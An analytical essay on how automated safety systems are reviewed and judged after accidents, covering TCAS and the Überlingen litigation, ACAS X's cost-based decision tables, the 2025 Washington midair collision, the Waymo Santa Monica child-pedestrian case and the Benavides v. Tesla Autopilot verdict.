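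Under ICAO's procedures, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller tells them to do something else, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once they report the advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft to change altitude or course until the pilots report that the conflict is over. These rules prevent the conflicting instructions that led to the fatal collision at Überlingen, provided that the controller hears the pilots' first report.

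The main exception is that pilots may refuse an order if obeying it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of an imminent stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or rising ground take priority over TCAS. This leaves pilots a narrow power of review, since they can reject an order because of a danger that TCAS doesn't take into account, but not because they think TCAS is wrong about the other aircraft.

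US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that doesn't respond to a TCAS order "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". It also says that a crew might hesitate for fear of later scrutiny by the FAA. Radiologists have the opposite worry, because they may be sued for overruling the software. In both cases, people's responses depend partly on how they expect to be judged afterwards, so pilots need to know in advance that nobody will punish them for leaving their assigned altitude to follow a TCAS order.

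### The families' case against the makers

Relatives of 30 of the Tupolev's passengers, most of them very young, sued two American companies over the TCAS equipment. Honeywell had designed and first made it, and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS) made it later. A federal judge in New Jersey sent the families to the courts in Spain, where the Tupolev had been heading. The Spanish Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) recounts the dispute in *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015).

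The families' main complaint was that TCAS had not reversed its order to the Boeing. TCAS II can reverse its order to one crew if the other disobeys. A reversal would have told the Boeing to climb once it was clear that the Tupolev was descending too. The installed version, 7.0, reversed an order only if the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in height. Two aircraft descending side by side might never meet that condition, although that is when they most need a reversal.

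Engineers already knew about this weakness. By 2000 there was a proposed software change, CP112, that dropped the 100-foot condition, and the families claimed that the makers had known of the problem since 1995. In 2001 two aircraft nearly collided in Japan after a crew manoeuvred against its TCAS order. The FAA cites both that incident and Überlingen as reasons for the eventual change.

The families also alleged a manufacturing fault. They said that the aircraft had been more than 100 feet apart for long enough that the equipment should have reversed its order, and that it failed to because it processed altitude data too slowly. Third, they complained that the makers' pilot manual didn't make clear that a TCAS order outranks a controller's.

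| Court | Design | Manufacture | Manual | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona trial court, 2010 | Defect not proved | Defect not proved | Defective | Honeywell: about $62,000 to $482,000 per victim for financial loss. ACSS: usually a fifth of that, plus about $200,000 for other loss |
| Barcelona appeal court, 2012 | Defective | Defective | Defective | Usually $1.5 million per victim from each company |
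| Supreme Court, 2015 | Makers not liable | Defective | Defective | ACSS's share halved |

The appeal court's awards against ACSS add up to $47.5 million. Those against Honeywell came to much less because it had settled with many of the families. The Supreme Court found that Swiss air traffic control shared the blame. Arizona law, which applied to ACSS, divides damages among everyone at fault, even those who aren't in the lawsuit, but New Jersey law, which applied to Honeywell, doesn't. Halving ACSS's awards would reduce its total to $23.75 million.

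### Judging a machine from its records

The manufacturing claim depended on what the equipment had recorded. The log showed the same altitude for up to four seconds at a time, although the aircraft were descending. The appeal court took this as evidence that the equipment was using old data. The makers replied that the equipment had processed the altitude every second but recorded it only in steps of 128 feet. At 1,200 feet a minute, an aircraft takes about six seconds to descend 128 feet, so a repeated figure would not show that the data was old.

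The Tribunal Supremo pointed out that the aircraft had at times been descending much faster than that. At 2,400 feet a minute, for example, the figure should change about every three seconds. But the makers also cited the BFU's conclusion that the conditions for a reversal had never arisen. The trial judge had thought it possible, or even probable, that the aircraft were far enough apart, but wanted more certainty. The appeal court was convinced that they were. The Tribunal Supremo could overturn that finding only for an obvious error, so it let the finding stand without having to settle the technical argument.

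ACSS had also submitted the software's source code, in several volumes. The Supreme Court said that judges plainly couldn't find an error of that kind by reading it. Disclosure is of little use to a reviewer who can't understand it, so a court in this position needs independent engineers to run the code on the recorded flight data.

The manual was easier to judge. It had served as a basis for the pilots' training and the airline's own instructions, and the BFU had recommended that the maker improve it. The Supreme Court held that a manual must also warn about foreseeable mistakes by others, such as a controller who contradicts TCAS. Disobedience was reasonably foreseeable because TCAS had a reversal function for crews that didn't obey.

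The courts examined the companies' work over the preceding years, including the manual they had written and the software they had installed. TCAS's behaviour in the last seconds mattered as evidence of how the companies had built it. None of the courts asked whether TCAS had behaved reasonably that night, as they might ask about a pilot.

### When the regulator has fixed the design

The Supreme Court cleared the makers of liability for the design defect because the FAA's technical standard prescribed the algorithm, and a maker that installed CP112 without approval couldn't have sold its equipment. These restrictions made sense because TCAS computers from different companies have to coordinate with one another, and CP112 might have produced repeated reversals, with an aircraft told to climb, then descend, then climb again.

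An improved version of the fix wasn't approved until April 2009, nearly seven years after the collision. That is a long delay to accept for a careful review before launch. The people who knew about the fault couldn't correct it alone, and the body that could approve the correction wasn't a defendant. The makers' defence is fair to them, but it means nobody had to answer in court for the most important design choice in the case.

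A regulator that sets a fixed design should therefore also have a deadline for deciding on proposed safety changes, and should publish its reasons if it misses that deadline. Faster approval would be risky too, since a hasty change to TCAS would affect thousands of aircraft. But once several crews have disobeyed TCAS instructions and come close to a collision, the decision to keep the old version also needs review.

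### ACAS X and its table of best actions

Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, for the FAA. They described how encounters might unfold and had a computer work out the best orders to give pilots, instead of writing rules such as the 100-foot condition by hand.

The system's designers first assigned probabilities to what might happen: the other aircraft may hold its course or start to climb, the altitude reading may be slightly wrong, and the pilot may respond late. They then set a very high penalty for a collision and small penalties for alerting the crew, reversing an order or demanding a steep climb. The best action is the one with the lowest expected penalty.

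Suppose a collision costs 1,000,000 points and an alert costs 100. In one situation, the chance of a collision is 1 in 5,000 if the system stays silent and 1 in 50,000 if it orders a climb:

silence: 1,000,000 / 5,000 = 200

climb: 100 + 1,000,000 / 50,000 = 120

The system should order the climb. If the chances of a collision with and without the climb were both a quarter as large, the penalty would be 50 points for silence and 105 for a climb, so the system should stay silent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the penalties determine when pilots hear an alert. If the designers tripled the penalty for a collision, the system would issue an alert in the second situation too, because silence would then carry a penalty of 150 points and a climb 115.

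The system can also wait a second and decide then, so a single comparison isn't enough. The computer therefore starts at the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is known, and works backwards one second at a time. For each combination of height difference, vertical speeds, remaining time and current order, it finds the action with the lowest expected penalty. It stores the results in a large table, and the equipment on the aircraft only has to look them up.

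This makes review easier in some ways. Nearly all the difficult choices are settled before the flight, and reviewers can use the table to look up what the system would do in any situation. They can also debate the costs, which are value judgements that pilots and controllers are competent to discuss. But nobody can read the whole table, and the only explanation for an entry is that it has the lowest cost. If the model of how pilots behave is wrong, the entries will be optimal for pilots who behave differently from real ones.

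### Simulation, proof and committee

Reviewers test ACAS X on simulated encounters based on radar recordings of real traffic. They count the collisions it would prevent, the new ones it would cause and the needless alerts, then the designers adjust the penalties and compute a new table. By the 3/n rule, a million simulated encounters without a collision would rule out collision rates above about 1 in 333,000. Test flights could not establish a limit nearly that low, but the limit applies only to encounters like the simulated ones. A simulation in which every crew obeys could not reproduce a collision like the one at Überlingen, where one crew went against its alert.

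A formal proof can cover every case within its assumptions. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University described the aircraft's movements mathematically and proved the conditions under which an order keeps them apart. They then checked the table in a version of the warning system still under development, and found some orders that did not meet these conditions. Random simulation could easily miss such cases. But the proof has to assume how the pilots will fly, and the real crew may fly differently.

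In the final review, specialists from manufacturers, airlines, pilots' groups and regulators work on committees at two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which published the standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018. This is closer to ordinary peer review than anything in the Canadian directive, because some members know from experience how an unexpected climb affects crowded airspace. Once the standard exists, regulators must still approve each maker's equipment and its installation in an aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2014) gives guidance for installing the older system.

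When pilots have only seconds to obey a warning, most of the review effort should come before the system is launched, because no later check can save the people on board. That review should concentrate on the assumptions about human behaviour, because those failed at Überlingen. Investigators are still needed to discover which assumptions are wrong, and somebody has to put their findings into the next version.

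### The Washington collision of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, blamed failures across the system. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and hadn't reviewed it adequately. Controllers also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another.

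The jet's TCAS worked as designed. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, it gave no resolution advisory because of its altitude limits. TCAS II doesn't issue these orders below about 1,000 feet, because aircraft that low have little room to descend and normal traffic near an airport would set off many needless alerts. The aircraft collided at about 300 feet, so the limit, though reasonable in general, left the jet's crew without an order when they needed one.

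The helicopter had no integrated system to warn of other aircraft, so the main safeguard was its crew's own judgement. The crew were wearing night vision goggles and flying above the permitted height, and they believed they could see the jet. Their judgement failed in conditions where a warning might have helped. AVweb reports that the investigators believe ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, could have greatly reduced the risk.

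*Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), published by ALPA, the largest US pilots' union, reports that the NTSB wants new and existing aircraft to move to the ACAS X warning system. The NTSB also wants older warning systems to show which way nearby aircraft are heading. Another recommendation concerns ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The US Senate unanimously passed a bill in December 2025 to put ADS-B In in more aircraft.

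The investigation produced 50 recommendations. In July, Homendy (2026) insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that all of them must be carried out to prevent another such collision. The NTSB can't order anyone to carry them out. As with CP112, investigators can identify a fix, but other bodies have to approve it, pay for it and install it.

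## The Waymo collision in Santa Monica and the model of an attentive driver

A car that meets a child in the road has a second or two to react, far less than TCAS gives a pilot, so nobody can review its decision before it acts. The NTSB is investigating such a case in Santa Monica, California, where a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. Her injuries were minor. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, claims that an attentive human driver would have hit her much harder, based on its own computer model of how such a driver would have reacted.

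### The collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., the taxi dropped off a passenger in front of the school. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, it then turned left and drove north at 17 mph. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, moved quickly between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the taxi's path. The taxi braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

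Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reports that Santa Monica police said the child had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) adds that fire department responders examined her and let her go.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, published five days later, says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its "peer-reviewed model," Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it has about 5.4 times as much at 14 mph as at 6 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the initial speed of about 17 mph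 but gives no speed at impact.

### What the regulator asked

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened its own investigation on 28 January. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was close to a school at drop-off time and young pedestrians were nearby, not whether a human would have braked later. It notes that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. The agency will also look at how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to the speed limit there, and what the company did after the impact.

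Waymo's comparison begins when the girl comes into view. NHTSA is also asking about the seconds before that, when the car was passing a line of stopped vehicles outside a school. A driver who reacts perfectly when a child appears may still have been driving too fast for the street.

Neither investigation seems to have produced a finding yet. When the NTSB released its preliminary account in March 2026, it was still investigating every aspect of the crash. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report of 9 November 2026 in The Straits Times, mentions NHTSA's investigation but gives no result. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also met with Waymo and reviewed the incident, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

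### How the reference driver works

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This imaginary driver is sober, alert and already looking at the danger when it develops. Hardly anyone drives like that all the time, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver.

It is hard to decide when the driver should start to react. Laboratory studies usually measure reaction time from a clear signal, such as a light coming on, but traffic often has no such signal. If the car ahead slows gently, a driver may need a couple of seconds to realise that it is stopping, and counting all of that time as slowness would be unfair.

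Waymo's researchers deal with this by treating a hazard as a surprise. They start the clock when the scene first departs from what the driver had reason to expect. They also mark a later moment, by which the danger would be obvious to anyone paying attention. The time between the two is short for a child who runs out and long for a car that slows gently. The driver's response time then grows with it, roughly along a straight line:

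response time = a + b × time for the danger to become obvious

The researchers estimated a and b from the reactions of real drivers in crashes and near crashes recorded in SHRP2, a large American study that put cameras and other instruments in volunteers' cars. As an invented example, if a is 0.5 seconds and b is 0.8, a driver responds after 0.66 seconds to a child who becomes obvious in 0.2 seconds, and after 2.1 seconds to a braking car that takes 2 seconds to become obvious.

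The model also has to describe what she does next. In the simplest case she brakes at a constant rate in a straight line, and her speed at impact follows from school physics:

impact speed² = approach speed² − 2 × braking rate × distance left when braking starts

A slower response leaves less distance for braking, so the car is still going faster when it hits.

In 2022 Waymo published a test of the model on reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona. In simulation, the company replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with the modeled driver and then with its own software. The modeled driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and cut the risk by 93%.

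The comparison between those two is reasonably fair because both faced the same crashes. But Waymo chose the test and ran it on its own product. The test was also small and included only crashes that a real driver had failed to avoid, so almost any competent substitute would look good by comparison. A fuller test would include conflicts in which people had avoided a crash, to see whether the software would have avoided one too.

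Such a test also can't show that the reference driver behaves like a person. That depends on how closely the model matches the reactions in the SHRP2 recordings, and a model that matches them well across many kinds of conflict might still do so poorly when a child runs out from between cars.

### What peer review of the model covers

Referees reviewing a paper on the reference driver can judge whether its definition of surprise makes sense, whether the data are suitable and whether the formula fits them. This review is useful, and few companies submit their benchmarks to it. But the referees did not review Waymo's calculation for the Santa Monica collision, which the company made later and has not published.

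To get from the method to 14 mph, somebody had to choose when the girl became visible to a person in the driver's seat, who would see the street from a different position than sensors on the roof. They also had to choose how long the danger took to become obvious, a braking rate, and perhaps an allowance for steering. Waymo's announcement gives none of these inputs. The method is sound, but it can give the wrong speed if an input is wrong, just as the kidney formula that doctors use to set a dose leads to the wrong dose if somebody enters an old weight.

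The driver's expectations may matter most. If response time depends on surprise, a driver who half expects children to run out should react sooner than one who expects an empty road. A careful driver has good reason to expect children outside a school at half past eight. Waymo hasn't said which of these drivers it modelled.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of what a reviewer would need, including video from at least 30 seconds before contact, the car's speed and acceleration, the paths it predicted for people nearby, and any simulations of the crash. Waymo has replied, but the public copy leaves out its answers. Federal investigators may therefore be able to check the calculation, but outside researchers can't.

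The NTSB has footage from the car and from a school security camera. It could ask engineers with no ties to Waymo to mark the moment when the girl became visible, without telling them which moment Waymo had chosen, and then run the model again. This would be a proper peer review of the claim about this crash, and it shouldn't take long.

### What separates 6 mph from 14

Anyone can do the calculation roughly by assuming that both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. From 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), a car needs about 3.6 metres to slow to 6 mph, but only 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres, or about 0.3 seconds, later than the Waymo.

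On these assumptions, Waymo's claimed advantage comes entirely from responding 0.3 seconds faster. This is plausible for a machine that doesn't have to move a foot from one pedal to another. But the gap is small enough that the inputs matter a good deal. If the human responded 0.1 seconds faster, the impact speed would be about 12 mph, and if she responded 0.1 seconds slower, it would be about 16 mph. Waymo gave a single figure with no range.

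The gap in response time also depends on the braking rate, and would be 0.42 seconds if both drivers braked more gently, at 5 metres per second squared. If Waymo assumed that the human brakes less hard than the car, some of the car's advantage comes from harder braking rather than quicker reactions.

The calculation takes the approach speed as given. Waymo compared its car with a human "in this same situation", which presumably means one also going 17 mph. The table shows what happens at other speeds if the girl appears at the same distance. The quick driver brakes as Waymo's car did, and the slower one brakes 0.3 seconds later.

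| Approach speed | Impact speed, quick driver | Impact speed, slower driver |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 2 mph |

The slower human driver, travelling at 12 mph, almost stops in time and hits the girl at 2 mph. That estimate is pessimistic, because the table assumes that Waymo's car began to brake the instant she appeared. If the car took 0.2 seconds to start braking, she must have been further away when she appeared, and the human at 12 mph would stop about 40 centimetres short of her. The girl was also crossing from the car's left and had almost cleared its path when it hit her near the right headlight, so a car that arrived a moment later might have missed her.

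An ordinary attentive person who had slowed to 12 mph would therefore have done better than Waymo's car did at 17.

The car itself would have needed to go only slightly slower. If it had braked at the same place and just as hard, it would have stopped in time from any speed up to

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

This result depends on Waymo's rounded figures but not on the assumed braking rate. The figures suggest that about 1 mph made the difference between a collision and a near miss.

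### Whether 17 mph was too fast

The car was within the 25 mph school-zone limit where it hit her, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, in the 15 mph zone.

That doesn't follow. With the braking assumed above, the car would have started to brake about 12 feet before impact, or 28 feet after leaving the stricter zone. To get from 15 to 17 mph over 28 feet, it would have needed an acceleration of only about 0.75 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. It had just turned the corner, so it may well have been accelerating. NHTSA has asked for the car's log, which should settle the matter.

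Even within the speed limit, drivers are supposed to slow down for hazards they can foresee, and here the signs were plain. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. Either way, parents had stopped in the road outside a school just before lessons, and the vehicles were tall enough to hide a child. The Waymo car had also just let out a passenger at the same school, so Waymo's system had good reason to expect people to step out of cars there.

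The choice of speed may still favour Waymo in one respect. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The table supports his point about speed, since a driver who passed the queue at the legal 25 mph and reacted as quickly as Waymo's car would have hit the girl at about 19 mph.

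Giving the reference driver the car's approach speed may make the comparison too harsh on the car if most people drive faster there, and too lenient if careful people drive slower. Investigators could find out by measuring how fast drivers pass the queue on ordinary school mornings, especially drivers who don't brake late or frighten anyone. The model could then include the speed an attentive driver would choose as well as how she would react. Until it does, investigators can use it to support the claim that the car reacted well, but not to answer NHTSA's question about caution.

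Other driverless cars can also react well without driving carefully. TCAS avoids this problem because people decide how close airliners may fly to each other, and the system acts only when those arrangements have failed. A driverless car decides both how carefully to drive and how to react in an emergency, so its reviewers have to judge both.

### Waymo's case from averages

Waymo's broader defence is that its cars crash less often than people do. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from November 2026, reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human-driven cars. In December 2025 the company claimed a fivefold reduction in crashes with injuries and a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

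If these figures are even roughly right, they are a strong argument for letting the cars drive. Suppose human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over the distance that Waymo's cars cover in a year. At a 95% reduction, the cars would seriously injure about five. If a regulator took the cars off the road because of one collision like the one in Santa Monica, and human drivers covered the same distance instead, about 95 additional people would be seriously injured each year.

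Waymo produces these figures itself. Outsiders can check part of the evidence, since Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA, but they rely largely on the company for the distance driven and on its researchers to choose which human drivers to compare with. A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re provided a partial check, using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human-driven cars. The study is more credible because insurers have money at stake in getting such numbers right, but its co-authors included Waymo staff.

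### Koopman and Widen's objections

The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen think the industry relies far too heavily on averages. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they accept that a driverless car should cause less harm overall than a human driver, but say this is not enough.

Part of their objection is about measurement. A new robotaxi on dry city streets may look very safe compared with the average American driver, but that average includes old cars, snow, dangerous rural roads and drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A fleet can also have fewer crashes than ordinary traffic because its automatic emergency braking prevents many of them, even if its automated driver causes a few that a person driving the same car would have avoided.

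Death rates are especially hard to measure because deaths are rare. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one for every 74 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does better. The fleet would also have to stay mostly the same over those miles. Waymo updates its software constantly, and a bad update could cause many crashes at once.

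Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the reference driver, which is a model of a sober human on the same street, in the same weather and at the same speed. In that respect it is a better benchmark than any average, because there is no dispute about whether snow or drunk driving skews the comparison.

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't answer the other part of their objection, which is about who gets hurt. They imagine a fleet that halves total deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept that. Less extreme cases could easily go unnoticed. For example, a driverless fleet could cause 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, ten instead of 200, but twice as many outside schools, four instead of two.

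Koopman and Widen also argue that a good average safety record doesn't excuse carelessness in a particular case. A person with 40 years of perfect driving is still at fault if she runs a red light while drunk, and they want the same rule to apply to a computer driver, even one that halves the death rate. A lawsuit over a Tesla has begun to test how far courts agree.

They want computer drivers to be good at avoiding crashes that other people start, and they mention pedestrians who cross away from official crossings. For the same reason, they want safety figures to include crashes in which the car wasn't legally at fault. On that view, the fact that the girl ran out in the middle of the block is a weak defense for Waymo, because a defensive driver allows for children doing that.

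Waymo's supporters could reply that no human meets this standard either. Plenty of good drivers would have passed that queue at 17 mph, and most would never have hit anyone. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to punish the company for a single collision. It is a less convincing reason to leave the software unchanged, because Waymo can make all its cars slow down beside stopped traffic outside a school, and no authority can do that with human drivers. If slowing down adds ten seconds to trips on a few streets, twice a day, the company would need a good reason not to do it.

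Waymo's overall safety record may justify keeping its cars on the road, even though the Santa Monica collision shows that they should pass schools more slowly. I think the company was wrong to present the collision as further proof of that overall record.

### School buses

Waymo's cars have had trouble around schools before. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 times that they illegally passed school buses, once while a child was crossing the road. Waymo updated the software and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. Riggs, who had looked into the Austin cases, told KQED that the cars weren't entirely at fault in all of them, and that a fleet that receives such corrections shouldn't make the same error twice.

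In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the correction had worked. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Crash statistics don't help much in checking such a correction, because a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus appears in them only if it hits someone.

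## Benavides v. Tesla and how courts judge automated driving

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a death in a crash involving Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Unlike the Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, this car had a driver, who was supposed to supervise it but was reaching for his phone. The jurors had to judge his conduct and Tesla's product together, although the legal tests for the two differ.

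### The crash

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. A message on the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake, but the car kept steering itself.

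The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee had dropped his phone and was feeling for it on the floor. The car went straight through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking."

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed only a visual alert.

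Engineers class Autopilot as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road, keep his hands on the wheel and take over when necessary. McGee admitted he knew this, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph.

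A rough calculation shows how early a warning would have had to come:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 62 mph, or 91 feet per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard travels about 136 feet before braking and another 180 before stopping, for a total of 316 feet. According to Tesla's manual, the collision warning monitored up to 525 feet ahead, so an alarm near that limit would have left McGee enough room to stop. When Autopilot shut off, the car was 150 feet from the Tahoe. McGee could no longer have stopped in time, but if the car had braked hard by itself from that point, it would have hit the Tahoe at about 25 mph.

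Tesla disputed that the car could have warned McGee or braked. It said that the warning and emergency braking were designed for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one, and that no other car on sale in 2019 would have avoided the crash. The two sides also disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the braking.

### The case against Tesla

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), their main complaints were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive.

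Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, and warned against using it where there might be pedestrians. McGee never read the manual, and the car let him use Autosteer on a road it wasn't meant for. The car had data on its location and the type of road, so Tesla could have blocked Autosteer there. General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system in this way.

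The car checked that drivers were attentive by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. After three warnings, it disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He would pull over, put the car in park and set off again with Autopilot back on, usually within a few minutes. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

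Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, argued that Tesla should have locked McGee out for a week after each strikeout. Moore reasoned that McGee would then have been steering for himself that night, or would have behaved better to avoid the ban. Tesla replied that under a different rule the earlier strikeouts would have fallen on different days, so nobody could know whether a ban would have covered that night. Bloom found this persuasive but left the question to the jury. She also observed that Tesla had since introduced a week-long suspension.

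Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Moore conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had run the same stop sign. But under Florida law, a defect only has to be a substantial cause of the injury, so a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver is also at fault.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla, which left 67% for McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. It set compensation at $129 million and added punitive damages against Tesla alone:

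33% × $129 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

Some reports, such as CarComplaints' *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*, put the damages at $329 million because they include McGee's share. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond. Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that the company had recklessly disregarded human life. A Florida appeal court had ruled out punitive damages in another Autopilot case in February 2025 because it considered Autopilot state of the art. Bloom answered that that court hadn't seen evidence that Tesla knew of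 the danger, or that other carmakers had found ways to avoid it.

The two sides also argued over the car's data. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had prevented the Florida Highway Patrol from obtaining the Autopilot data, and offered this as a further ground for punitive damages. According to Marquette University Law School, there were also suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data its cars would normally keep. In an order before the trial, Bloom mentioned the plaintiffs' claim about the Highway Patrol but didn't decide whether it was true.

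The plaintiffs' experts eventually had the car's log and a video marked with the objects it had detected. Without that evidence, they would have struggled to show that the car had detected the Tahoe. A carmaker that designs the software and stores the data may be the only party that knows which records exist. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring the car to send its crash data to an independent body and the manufacturer at the same time.

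Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

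The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. Kuai Keji (快科技, 2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a report by Electrek, says they want the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. A limit based on Tesla's own share of the compensation would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The $200 million in punitive damages could stand if the limit were based on the full $129 million in compensation, since three times that is $387 million.

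Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that such verdicts give companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both could be right, because a large award discourages innovation at a company that can't tell in advance what a court will require, but gives a company that has ignored a specific warning a reason to make its products safer.

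### Careless conduct and defective design

In a negligence case, the court asks whether someone took reasonable care, which McGee plainly didn't. If the claim is against a carmaker, the court would examine how its engineers and managers behaved, including what they tested, what they knew and how they responded to earlier crashes.

In a product liability case, the court asks whether the product was defective. If liability is strict, as it was in *Benavides*, the company can be liable however careful it was. Florida courts can find a design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. They can also compare its risks with those of a reasonable alternative design, but unlike many other American courts, they don't require proof that a feasible alternative existed.

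Only claims for defective design and inadequate warnings reached the jury, so it could award compensation without finding that anyone at Tesla had been careless. It had to consider the company's conduct mainly when deciding punitive damages.

The same records can serve both kinds of claim, but they prove different things.

| Evidence | To prove negligence | To prove a defective design |
|---|---|---|
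| Logs | What the company could have learned about misuse, such as the 23 strikeouts | What the car detected, and whether it warned or braked |
| Software version | Which known faults the company had left in place | Which design the court is judging |
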